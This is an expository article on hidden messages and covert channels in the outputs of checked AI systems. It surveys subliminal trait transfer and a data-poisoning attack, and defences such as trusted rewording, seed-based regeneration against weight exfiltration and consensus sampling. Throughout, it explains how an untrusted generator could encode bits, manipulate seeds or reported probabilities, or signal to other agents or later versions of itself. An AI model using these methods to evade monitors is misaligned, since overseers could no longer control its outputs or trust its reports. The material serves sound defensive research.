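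Cloud and colleagues found similar transfer through computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning. They also trained a teacher to behave badly in a wide range of situations. Its number sequences passed this behavior on to students, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

This transfer happens because the trait slightly changes which outputs the teacher produces, and training on those outputs pushes the student towards the same trait. No sender composes a message, and the teacher and student have not agreed on a code that the student could decode. Experimenters often tell the teacher to imbue its answers with its love for the animal, but the effect also occurs with teachers that acquired the trait through training instead of instructions.

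The number of acceptable artifacts still limits how much information can pass. If each problem has only one acceptable artifact, two generators that solve the same problems produce identical training data, whatever their traits, so no trait can pass from the artifacts to a student. Most training data has far more capacity. In one version of the experiment in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026), the student trained on 7,500 answers, each containing up to ten numbers below 1,000. Those answers could carry about 750,000 bits, and identifying one of the 12 animals tested takes only 3.6 bits. Noise that removed 97 per cent of the capacity would still leave more than 20,000 bits.

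The main known restriction is that the teacher and student usually need a common origin. Yanagisawa and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues showed reliable transfer only between models that started from the same initial weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as most consistent when both derive from the same model. A generator and its successor often share an origin, so this restriction offers little protection when developers train a new version on an older version's proofs.

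Releasing only sampled text may also limit what passes from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned a numerical task with answers of four whole numbers, and the student trained on the teacher's continuations of unrelated word lists. The student partly learned the task when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for possible next words, but not when it trained only on the words sampled from them. An operator who releases finished proofs without those probabilities would have blocked this transfer.

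### When the training data is reworded

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass through rewording alone. They gave a teacher 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals and told it to paraphrase them faithfully. One model scored how well each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal. A second model rechecked samples of the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2 per cent. The student trained on 10,000 paraphrases. For comparison, another student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no special instructions. All the teachers and students started as the same model, GPT-4.1 nano.

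The student whose teacher loved dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison student. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point difference for owls could have been chance. Sentences that insulted the animal produced similar differences of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced this kind of transfer in another model, using a preference for tigers, and traced it to a single direction in the model's internal activity.

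In both studies the biased model did the rewording, so neither tests rewording by a trusted model as a defence. They do show a risk of that defence, because a trusted model with an unwanted trait could pass it to every model later trained on text it has reworded.

Other researchers reworded the questions and kept the teacher's answers unchanged. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found that this reduced the transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried it on arithmetic problems with five open models and found that students still acquired the trait in many cases.

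Without rewording, the average effect in their experiments was much smaller than 48 points. Training on number sequences from a biased teacher raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.03 points for a neutral teacher. Individual results varied widely. One small model's probability of naming eagles rose from 0.5 to 52 per cent, but its probability of naming elephants fell from 26 to 4 per cent after training on data from an elephant-loving teacher. *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes the effect as widespread but brittle, because changing a single detail of an experiment can remove it.

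Draganov, Dur and colleagues come closest to testing a second model as a defence in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). They adapted subliminal learning into a deliberate attack on training data, and the attack still worked after another model had paraphrased every sample. They also report that the attack worked regardless of which model produced the data and which one trained on it. Whether the two models share an origin may therefore matter less when the transfer is deliberate.

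Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success by changing how the student learns. They penalized the student for departing from its original behaviour, measured by the KL divergence, and gradually relaxed the penalty after the first third of training. On the arithmetic problems, this reduced the average increase in the trait from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. The students' test scores still rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty, although one of the five models improved by about seven points less. The method is promising for developers who train on a generator's proofs. However, they couldn't test whether the penalty prevents harmful behaviour from transferring, because they couldn't reliably make it transfer between their small models.

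### Rewriting a proof from its outline

A second model can reword a formal proof much more aggressively than a loan summary, because the kernel can check the reworded proof, just as it can a normalized one, and prevent the release of a false theorem. The experiments by Anwar, Gisler, Yanagisawa and their colleagues used loan summaries, coin flips, everyday sentences, number sequences and school arithmetic. None used formal proofs, so the results don't show how much of a Lean proof a rewording model would keep. But the choices in the proof can again be counted.

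How well rewording removes hidden messages depends on what the trusted model is given. A model that gets the whole file may copy much of it. In Anwar and colleagues' test, between 46 and 74 per cent of the pairs of neighbouring words in the mildly reworded summaries also appeared in the originals. The file could even contain a comment with an instruction to keep a particular phrase.

A safer method is to give the trusted model only an outline. A small program extracts the statements of the theorem and its lemmas, replaces the lemmas' names with numbers and sorts the statements by a fixed rule. The trusted model then writes a new proof of each statement, and the kernel checks the result. If the trusted model sees nothing else from the generator, its proof can't reveal more about the generator's secrets than the outline does, because processing data can't add information about a secret. The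 operator can therefore again calculate a limit on the leaked information, which is the logarithm of the number of possible outlines.

In the earlier example of a Lean file with 168 bits of free choice, this method removes the 47 bits in the lemma name, the 61 bits in the order, and all 50 bits in the choice of steps, because the trusted model now makes those choices itself. The 50 bits include the ten that normalization left because the alternatives relied on different facts. The remaining ten bits came from useless lemmas, and the program can delete any that the new proof doesn't use.

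The generator still chooses which lemmas to include, and the 168 bits don't include this choice. If the program didn't sort the lemmas, the trusted model might also keep their order, which would restore up to 61 bits. Rewording also preserves the overall plan of the proof. An outline that mentions Fermat numbers reveals which proof about primes the generator chose, however the trusted model words it.

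Having a trusted model rewrite a program can remove choices the generator made where the specification left them open. Suppose a program must sort records by date, but the specification doesn't say how to order records from the same day. The generator could hide a message in that order. A trusted model that sees only the instruction "sort by date" would choose the order itself. But if the generator chose between two sorting methods and the outline given to the trusted model named one, that choice would remain.

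Rewriting is less effective at removing hidden messages from plans such as the storm repairs, where the order of the work can carry the message. The trusted model could remove the message by choosing its own order, but then the operator would no longer be using the generator's plan.

### When the trusted model gets stuck

An operator wants the generator because it can find proofs that trusted models can't, so the trusted model may be unable to fill in the outline. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of proving each of 20 lemmas. If its failures are independent, it has only about a 36 per cent chance of proving all 20. Three independent tries per lemma would raise this to more than 99 per cent, but a lemma the model fails to prove once is likely to be hard, so the model is likely to fail on it again.

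The operator could ask the generator for a more detailed outline, but that would also give the generator more choices in which to hide a message. If each additional lemma has four workable versions, 30 more lemmas can carry another 60 bits. In the extreme case, the outline becomes as detailed as the original proof and can hide just as much.

Another option is to normalize the generator's own proofs of the hard lemmas and keep them, but the generator could then hide its message in those proofs. If it could predict which lemmas the trusted model would fail to prove, it could also divide the argument so that those lemmas contained more of its own steps.

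The operator can avoid both problems by leaving gaps in the released proof. The kernel first checks the generator's complete proof, and the operator then deletes it. The trusted model proves as many of the lemmas as it can, and the operator marks the rest as checked but not shown. The pattern of gaps adds no information beyond the outline, because it depends only on the lemmas' statements and the trusted model's random choices.

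If a bug were found in the proof checker's kernel, the operator still couldn't recheck the deleted proofs. The missing proofs would tend to be those of the hardest lemmas, which are often the ones mathematicians most want explained.

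## Fixing the random choices and comparing several models

A rewording model replaces the generator's wording with its own. Two other remedies keep the generator's wording but remove its control over which of its possible outputs it produces. In the first, the operator fixes the random numbers in advance and regenerates the output on a trusted computer. In the second, the operator compares the probabilities that several models assign to the output, and tends to release it only if those probabilities are similar.

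### Regenerating an output from its seed

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program uses a random number to pick one. The program derives its random numbers from a *seed*, so the same seed always gives the same numbers.

Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 50 per cent, "a" 30 per cent and "this" 20 per cent. The program picks "the" if its random number is below 0.5, "a" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "this" if it is higher. If the seed produces 0.62, the only correct choice is "a". Anyone with the model, the input and the seed can repeat the calculation and would notice if a server had written "the" instead to send a hidden bit.

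*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a company's model. The attacker wants to steal the model's weights, the numbers that define it, by hiding them in answers to customers. The company can't block the answers because it has to send them, so it logs every input, output and seed, and a separate verification server checks a random sample with a trusted copy of the model. The verification server runs each sampled answer through the copy in a single pass and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position, given the logged text before it. One mismatch therefore doesn't affect the rest of the check, and the single pass is several times faster than generating the answer.

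The recomputed tokens don't always match the originals, even if nobody has tampered with them. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the type of chip and how many requests the server is handling at once. In the example, if the random number is 0.79999 and rounding moves the upper boundary for "a" from 0.80000 to 0.79998, the choice changes from "a" to "this".

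Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left the choice open for only about 2 per cent of tokens, so about 98 per cent should match. The share left open depends on the equipment. When they sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers split at about 5 per cent of the points in the text. With a Llama model on their own machines, the answers split at only 0.2 per cent of the points.

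### From matching tokens to a limit in bits

The verifier turns these mismatches into a limit by estimating which tokens ordinary rounding could have produced at each position. A choice among n plausible tokens can carry log₂ n bits, and the limit for a whole text is the sum of these amounts over its positions.

Honest answers occasionally contain a token that the verifier flags as implausible, so the operator can't treat every such token as an attack. Rinberg and colleagues noticed that these tokens are nearly always among the model's highest-rated candidates. In their main results, an implausible token counts as suspicious if it is among the model's top eight candidates, and it adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the attacker's total. Any other implausible token counts as dangerous and adds about 16 bits, the most that a free choice from the whole vocabulary can carry.

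They tested four open models on 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, with 30 billion parameters, the limit on hidden information was below 0.5 per cent of the 16 bits per token, or 0.08 bits. A 1,000-token text could hide at most 80 bits, or ten characters. At a terabyte of answers a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because it is given as below 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions.

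The 200-fold reduction is relative to an attacker who can send any token, which would produce gibberish. An attacker whose messages must pass for ordinary text can send far fewer bits per token to begin with. If ordinary text left one bit per token, the reduction to 0.08 bits would be about twelvefold. Attackers may also be able to choose prompts that leave more tokens open. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that such prompts can double the capacity and so halve the slowdown to about 100-fold.

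Random sampling works well against theft on this scale. If 1 per cent of messages carry a payload, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. An operator worried about one small message in one plan would have to check every plan before releasing it.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server could follow a fixed rule whenever several tokens are plausible, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. This applies normalization to rounding errors and would reduce the remaining choice.

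### Who picks the seed

Fixing the seed achieves little if the generator, or the server that runs it, can choose the seed. Like a signer who tries many random numbers, a server that tries 1,024 seeds and selects which output to release can send up to 10 bits, and every token will still match. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume that nobody can choose or influence the seed, and that the number of restarts is limited and open to audit. Dalrymple's certified random numbers serve the same purpose for plans. Like those numbers, the seed must be drawn last, after the operator has fixed the model and the input.

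Two parties that distrust each other can produce a seed together. Each picks a random number and commits to it in sealed form. Both then reveal their numbers and add them, wrapping around to zero after a fixed maximum. The sum is random as long as at least one party picked its number at random. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin-flip protocol of this kind between a data centre's owner and an inspector. The resulting random numbers replace fields in network messages that could otherwise carry hidden data. The party that reveals its number last can still refuse if it dislikes the sum, so a refusal must not lead to a new draw.

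A public seed lets anyone who has the model repeat the check, but it also helps the receiver work out where the server had a choice. Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter limits for a receiver who doesn't know the seed, if the server has little time to search for convenient outputs. If 2 per cent of tokens have two plausible values, the limit is slightly above 0.02 bits per token, or about 20 bits in 1,000 tokens. They describe this as a simplified model, because an attacker might find inputs with more open choices. Publishing the seed later for an audit would undo the tighter limits, because the receiver can wait for the seed.

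### A payload that the model itself prefers

Regeneration shows that the stated model produced the output from the stated input and seed. Rinberg and colleagues note that it offers no defence when a model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. Nor does it offer any defence when a model reveals other payloads this way. If a generator, run exactly as specified, put the eight storm repairs in an order that encoded a password from its input, the trusted copy would produce the same order and every token would match.

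The seed only determines which output the program draws from the model's probabilities. A model that gives one output a probability of 100 per cent will produce it with any seed. Regeneration makes the output depend only on the model, the input and the seed, so a hidden message can't include a secret that the server picked up elsewhere. But the generator is the untrusted part of a checked AI system, and a faithful copy of it is no more trustworthy than the original.

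### Consensus sampling

Comparing a model with other models can reveal a preference that a copy of the same model would repeat. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts from the fact that a generative model can usually compute the probability that it would have produced a given output. A model that hides a message gives its chosen output a much higher probability than other models do.

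The operator has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm runs for at most R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Release y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If y isn't released, start the next round. After R failed rounds, *abstain*, which means releasing nothing.

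Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe outputs,

chance of an unsafe output ≤ R × average chance among the s safest models.

In one round, the chance of releasing y equals the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is at most the average probability that any s safe models assign to y, and running R rounds multiplies the chance by at most R. The operator doesn't have to specify which outputs are unsafe. The unsafe set could be all texts that spell out a particular 67-bit number in a secret code. A safe model would write such a text by accident about once in 2⁶⁷ tries, so R times that chance is still negligible.

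The multiple matters more when failures are common. Adam Kalai, in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, pointed out that if users can trick current models into harmful answers perhaps 5 per cent of the time, a guarantee of at most ten times that rate is little use.

The abstention rate after R rounds is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the chance that a single round releases something. Kalai and colleagues bound this rate using the *overlap* Δ of the safe models, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives that output. The overlap is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if they have no possible output in common. If s of the k models are safe, and s is more than half of k, the algorithm abstains with probability at most (1 − Δ/s)ᴿ. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, this bound is 0.9ᴿ, or about 35 per cent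 after ten rounds.

### Two models and three plans

Suppose a checker accepts three plans and a receiver would read plan 3 as a signal. Model A is safe, and model B favours plan 3. The operator doesn't know which model is safe and sets s = 1.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability under B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Chance of being drawn (the average) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
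| Chance of release once drawn | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Chance of release in one round | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each round releases a plan with probability Z = 0.6. With R = 3, the algorithm abstains with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, and releases plan 3 with probability 15.6 per cent. That is within the guaranteed limit of 3 × 10 = 30 per cent and about half the probability from picking a model at random. Using A alone would lower it to 10 per cent, and the operator would prefer to do that if it knew that A was the safe model.

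B could do better by giving plan 3 a probability of 1. The algorithm could then never release plans 1 or 2, because the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each would be zero. With R = 3, it would release plan 3 about 27 per cent of the time and abstain the rest of the time. The guarantee would still hold, but every plan released would be the one B favours. Adding a third model that behaves like A would help. With s = 2, the algorithm would release plan 3 about 17 per cent of the time, release one of the other plans about 74 per cent of the time, and abstain 9 per cent of the time.

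*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes consensus sampling for this weakness against manipulated models and for abstaining too often. It proposes a variant that always answers, by falling back on one of the rejected candidates after R rounds. This adds a risk equal to the probability of reaching the fallback times the probability that the fallback is unsafe. The added risk is small when the models overlap well, but when they hardly overlap, nearly every answer comes from the fallback, which the original guarantee barely covers.

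Kalai and colleagues tested their own version on images, in what they describe as a sanity check. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of an image model, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. In 30 trials for each setting, the algorithm never released a picture with a number in it. It abstained in 37 per cent of trials with one round, 10 per cent with three and none with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the third assigned its own picture a probability of 1, which made it simple to detect.

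### Why long proofs may not overlap

Small differences in style can add up over a long output. Suppose two safe models choose between two equivalent proof steps, and one picks the first step 60 per cent of the time while the other picks it 40 per cent of the time. The overlap between their output distributions is 0.8 for a single choice, about 0.04 for 100 independent choices, and less than one in a billion for 1,000.

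More rounds can make up for a small overlap, but they weaken the guarantee. For two models with an overlap of 0.04, bringing abstentions below 5 per cent takes about 70 rounds, which raises the permitted risk to 70 times that of the safer model. The proof with 1,000 choices would need about 18 billion rounds.

The calculation assumes that the choices are independent. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good language model may keep to a convention once the text has adopted it, in which case the differences wouldn't accumulate. But they also cite experiments in which Vyas and colleagues found little overlap in long texts, even between models trained by the same method.

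An operator could increase the overlap by accepting only proofs in canonical form. Models whose proofs differed only in names, comments or the order of lemmas would then assign their probability to the same file. Models that had learned different proofs of the theorem about primes would still have no overlap. Kalai and colleagues suggest training large models to imitate a common target, such as the proofs that a small, trusted model would write if it could write only valid ones.

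Comparing the models one token at a time avoids the problem of length. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train a separate model on each of several datasets. One of their methods takes the smallest probability any model gives to each possible next token, then scales these probabilities up to add to 1. A fresh model trained on text generated from these probabilities learned the skills the datasets shared but largely did not pick up unwanted traits from single datasets, including animal preferences passed on through number sequences.

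This works better against accidental traits than against deliberate messages. In the example, a hostile model that put all its probability on plan 3 would leave that plan as the only option, and the scaling would raise its probability from 0.1 to 1. At each step, a hostile model could force any token that the other models gave a nonzero probability.

Lack of overlap is also a problem for the work operators most want from an advanced generator. If only one model can find a proof, the others give it almost no probability, and the algorithm abstains. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because the only model able to find the proof may also be the malicious one.

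### What each method has to trust

Regeneration protects against tampering by the machine that runs the model, while consensus sampling protects against a minority of unsafe models. To regenerate an output, the operator needs a trusted copy of the model, a trusted verification server, complete logs and a seed that nobody chose. The operator also has to accept any bias in the model's own choices. Consensus sampling needs enough safe models, but nobody has to know which ones they are. If the safe models came from one developer or trained on one another's outputs, though, they might share an unwanted trait, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that an output is safe.

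The operator also has to be able to read the models' probabilities and rely on them. Suppose model B reports the same probabilities as A but secretly always submits plan 3. The two models then appear to agree on everything, and the algorithm releases every draw. Plan 3 comes out 55 per cent of the time in a single round, although the guarantee allows only 10 per cent. To prevent this, the operator can run the models itself, or use regeneration to confirm that each draw came from the stated probabilities. The two methods work better together than either does alone.

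They also allow hidden messages of different lengths. Regeneration's limit of 0.08 bits per token grows with the length of the text, while the limit for consensus sampling depends only on the number of rounds, R. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models have no more influence than somebody who sees R drafts by the safe models and either picks one or rejects them all. This person has R + 1 options, so the unsafe models can add at most log₂(R + 1) bits to what the safe models would have revealed. With R = 3, the limit is 2 bits per output. One output a day would meet Dalrymple's suggested allowance, but a hundred outputs could carry 200 bits.

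### What an abstention reveals

An outsider who sees an abstention can infer that the models probably disagreed about that input, and a hostile model can cause such disagreement on purpose. In the example with two models, abstentions occur 6.4 per cent of the time when B behaves as in the table, and 73 per cent of the time when B supports only plan 3. Seeing an abstention therefore multiplies a receiver's odds of the second case over the first by about eleven. B could also force an abstention every time by giving all its probability to an output that A would never produce, but it cannot do this when there is a safe majority and enough overlap.

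The limit of log₂(R + 1) bits already counts abstention as one of the options, so abstaining can't leak anything beyond it. The limit holds even if an outsider can tell from the delay how many rounds the algorithm took. It doesn't hold if the outsider can read the rejected drafts, since some of those come straight from the hostile model. The operator therefore has to delete the rejected drafts.

Even when every model is honest, an abstention can reveal confidential data, as the database auditor's refusals did. If two models agree on routine medical cases and differ on rare ones, an abstention suggests that the patient's case was unusual.

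## Whether a few bits can do harm

Most of these remedies reduce a channel's capacity without closing it. Consensus sampling with three rounds still lets unsafe models add as many as 2 bits to each output, and Dalrymple suggested that 2 bits a day might be acceptable. How reassuring these limits are depends on what a receiver could do with so few bits.

### The case for a low limit

Detailed instructions take many bits to send. A 500-word page has about 3,000 characters. Even if compression reduced English to one bit per character, a generator limited to 2 bits a day would need more than four years to send the page.

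Software and model weights are far longer. In a reply to Dalrymple that appears in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Geoffrey Irving mentioned a rate of one bit per sentence. At that rate, a gigabyte would take eight billion sentences. Even a limit this loose would make it hard to steal a large model, though a ten-character password could still leak in 80 sentences.

Someone must also be able to read a message for it to do harm, which may give the operator a second defence. In the forum discussion that led to Dalrymple's five measures, a critic pointed out that a weak guard can't police a model that answers in a code the guard can't read, such as base64, a standard way of writing any data mostly as letters and digits. A defender of checked AI replied that a gate could reject any output it couldn't interpret. The same participant thought that a gate should be able to detect any message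 a receiver could read.

This argument works well when the receiver is a machine with a published input format. Suppose the output goes to a machine that assembles DNA from a list of letters. The machine responds only to that list, so a gate that reads the same format can work out exactly what the machine will build before it starts.

The argument fails when the receiver has a secret key that the gate lacks. If the key is random and as long as the message, each of 1,024 acceptable plans is equally likely to stand for any of 1,024 messages, even if the gate has every other detail of the code. If an honest generator also chooses evenly among the plans, the relative entropy (KL divergence) between honest and message-carrying output is zero. Schroeder de Witt told Quanta Magazine that in that case statistical analysis can't be relied on to uncover the secret.

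The generator and receiver don't need to share a key in advance. Schroeder de Witt cites 2026 work by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir in which two agents establish one through hidden messages alone, provided their traffic is unpredictable enough. A low limit on hidden bits helps by slowing the exchange. A common method of key exchange sends 256 bits in each direction, which would take 128 days each way at 2 bits a day. Copies of one model could skip this step by deriving a key from their shared weights. An operator with the same weights would have to guess how they derived it.

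The parties may also share a convention they never agreed on. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Two strangers told to name the same positive number, without conferring, may both say 1. A gate built on a similar model might arrive at the same convention, so the defender's argument is stronger here than when the parties share a secret key. But when several conventions would work equally well, chance events in training can determine which one a group of AI agents adopts. Schroeder de Witt argues that an observer who can't repeat the training generally can't predict the result.

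A gate may be unable to block a one-bit message even if it is programmed with the convention. Suppose an even-numbered plan means yes and an odd-numbered plan means no. Every honest plan is also even- or odd-numbered, so the gate has no reason to reject any particular plan. It could check for a pattern across plans only if it also had the question and the true answers. The probability that the plans for 20 customers would all match the true answers by chance is about one in a million.

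### Strategic confinement

Schroeder de Witt argues for the other side by changing Lampson's billing example so that the customer loses her best defence, which is to write the bill herself. The billing routine sits inside an old proprietary program, so she can only check that the amount looks plausible. Her only remaining protection is a limit on total leakage, equal to the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills.

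He then assumes that the service program and its owner are *strategic*, meaning that they can reason about each other's choices and share some knowledge of the world. The service program can search the confidential data for a fact that is quick to state and very damaging, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. An ordinary program would not favor that fact over any other part of the record.

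The owner can work out which fact a partner would choose, because both know what is damaging. The bill therefore needs to carry only the answer, not the question, and a yes or no takes one bit. Schroeder de Witt calls this the *strategic confinement problem*. The harm is no longer limited even when the limit on leakage holds.

He argues that systems of AI agents generally have this problem. Nobody can fully specify how a trained model will behave, and the planning and coordination skills that make agents useful also help them choose what to signal. As evidence that shared expectations are enough, he cites experiments in which language models settled on common conventions in coordination games. He also cites preliminary work suggesting that agents' ability to find compatible schemes depends on shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge. His own note is a conceptual argument and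 doesn't report an experiment.

A bit can also do harm by telling the receiver when to act or which plan to follow. Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to Robert Aumann's 1974 work on *correlated equilibrium*, which showed how players can use a small signal to choose among several workable joint plans. Similarly, the ten bits in Simmons's missile example were dangerous because the receiver already had missiles to aim at the silo.

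Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the receiver already has. One bit is enough to tell a receiver which of two prepared attacks to carry out, but a receiver who lacks the instructions for an attack needs a long message.

### The same bit used in two ways

Suppose a customer's record has 10,000 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 as far as the receiver knows. One bit shows whether she has a particular illness, and disclosing it would cost her $100,000. Disclosing any other bit would cost her $1. A covert channel can carry one bit.

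A faulty program leaks a bit from a random position. Even if the receiver knows the position, the expected cost to the customer is only about $11, because the chance that the bit concerns the illness is one in 10,000. A strategic program also leaks one bit, but it chooses the one about the illness, which costs the customer $100,000. Publishing all 10,000 bits of the record would cost $109,999, so that one bit causes 91 per cent of the damage that full publication would.

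The result depends on how unevenly the damage is distributed. If every bit cost about $11, the strategic program could do no more harm than the faulty one. But a strategic program can go beyond the bits in the record. It could combine hundreds of entries to infer something that no single entry shows, such as whether the customer will default.

One could object that this is only compression, because the parties' shared expectations act as a codebook. Without that codebook, a sender would need about 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,000) to identify one of 10,000 possible questions and one more bit to answer it, or about 14.3 bits in total. Schroeder de Witt accepts this description and notes that classical confinement already allowed for any code. But he argues that the danger lies in what the sender chooses to preserve, because a strategic sender compresses the record into whatever fact will do the most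 harm.

This is a fair reply, though a cautious security analyst might already have assumed that the sender would leak the worst possible bit. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers in *quantitative information flow* have long measured leaks by their value to an adversary as well as their size. In their models the analyst specifies that value, but in his problem the agents decide what is worth sending, and may use knowledge that the overseer lacks. He mainly warns against treating a small capacity as proof of small harm.

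By this count, the lack of a codebook may also give little protection. At 2 bits a day, sending 14.3 bits takes eight days. If the parties can narrow the possibilities to eight questions, they need only 4 bits, which take two days.

### When a limit on bits also limits harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if the designer can also establish at least one of three things:

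- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties lack the shared knowledge or expectations they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

The entropy of a fact is the average number of bits needed to report it. It is one bit for a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and much less if the answer is nearly always no. If one person in 1,000 has an illness, the entropy is about 0.011 bits per person. With an efficient code, 2 bits a day would be enough to report on about 175 people.

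The condition about entropy seems too weak as worded, because an uncertain answer can still do harm. Settling a question with two equally likely answers takes one bit, but a channel with a capacity of half a bit can let the receiver answer correctly 89 per cent of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter requirement, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact. He says this means removing the channel when the sender is strategic.

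Capacity can also understate a leak. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) considers capacity suitable for covert channels, where two parties cooperate, but notes that it counts only what the receiver can reconstruct reliably. Another measure, *maximal leakage*, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can multiply the chance of guessing a secret correctly.

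Capacity and maximal leakage differ greatly for the synonym that a trusted model swaps 40 per cent of the time. The capacity is 0.029 bits, but the maximal leakage is log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits, which is nine times as much. A receiver who uses the synonym to guess the answer to an evenly balanced question will be right 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. An insurer screening thousands of applicants could profit from that improvement.

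### What a designer can take away

A few bits in a checked artifact can do harm only if the generator has information worth sending, a receiver can act on it, and the two share a convention for encoding it. Removing any one of these conditions would prevent the harm, but some are much easier to remove than others.

The convention is probably the hardest to control. Even models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so the same choices may stand out to them. Schroeder de Witt concedes that the tools for controlling access are well developed, but that it is far less clear what could control common knowledge. An overseer could pose as the receiver to find out whether the generator is signalling, but agents that can authenticate their messages would recognize the impostor.

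Designers have more control over the receiver. If another AI system reads the plans, they can restrict its permissions so that it could do little in response to a signal to act. They can also keep artifacts away from people. Dalrymple has suggested that, until researchers work out how to give AI systems the right values, the most capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving agreed goals in the world. In one of his examples, robots install solar panels and talk to people only through a highly structured script. Joe Collman objected that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly, and noted that leaving out information can be a form of manipulation. Designers also can't choose who reads a published proof or who sees a repair plan carried out in the street.

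Withholding sensitive data from the generator is often the simplest measure. If nothing the generator can access depends on a secret, its artifacts can't reveal that secret, whatever the channel's capacity. A generator looking for a proof about prime numbers doesn't need customer records. A hospital rota is harder, because the generator has to know who can't work nights. The operator can replace names with numbers and leave out the reasons, but the restriction alone could still suggest that someone is pregnant or ill.

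Training may also have given the generator sensitive information. One proposal on a forum is to train a specialized system only on data that would be equally likely in a universe with different physics and life forms. The system would also have no clock, network access or source of random numbers, so it couldn't learn particular facts about human psychology or viruses.

Random memory errors could in principle let in outside information, but they are rare. At the highest rate cited in that discussion, 20 errors per billion device-hours, a training run of three million device-hours would average 0.06 errors. A software bug that let in outside information would be a more serious risk.

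This degree of isolation might suit a theorem prover, but a hospital planner needs information about people. Even an isolated prover could discover something worth sending, such as a bug in Lean's kernel. Describing the bug might take thousands of bits, but the prover could use a single bit to signal to a later version of itself that a bug exists.
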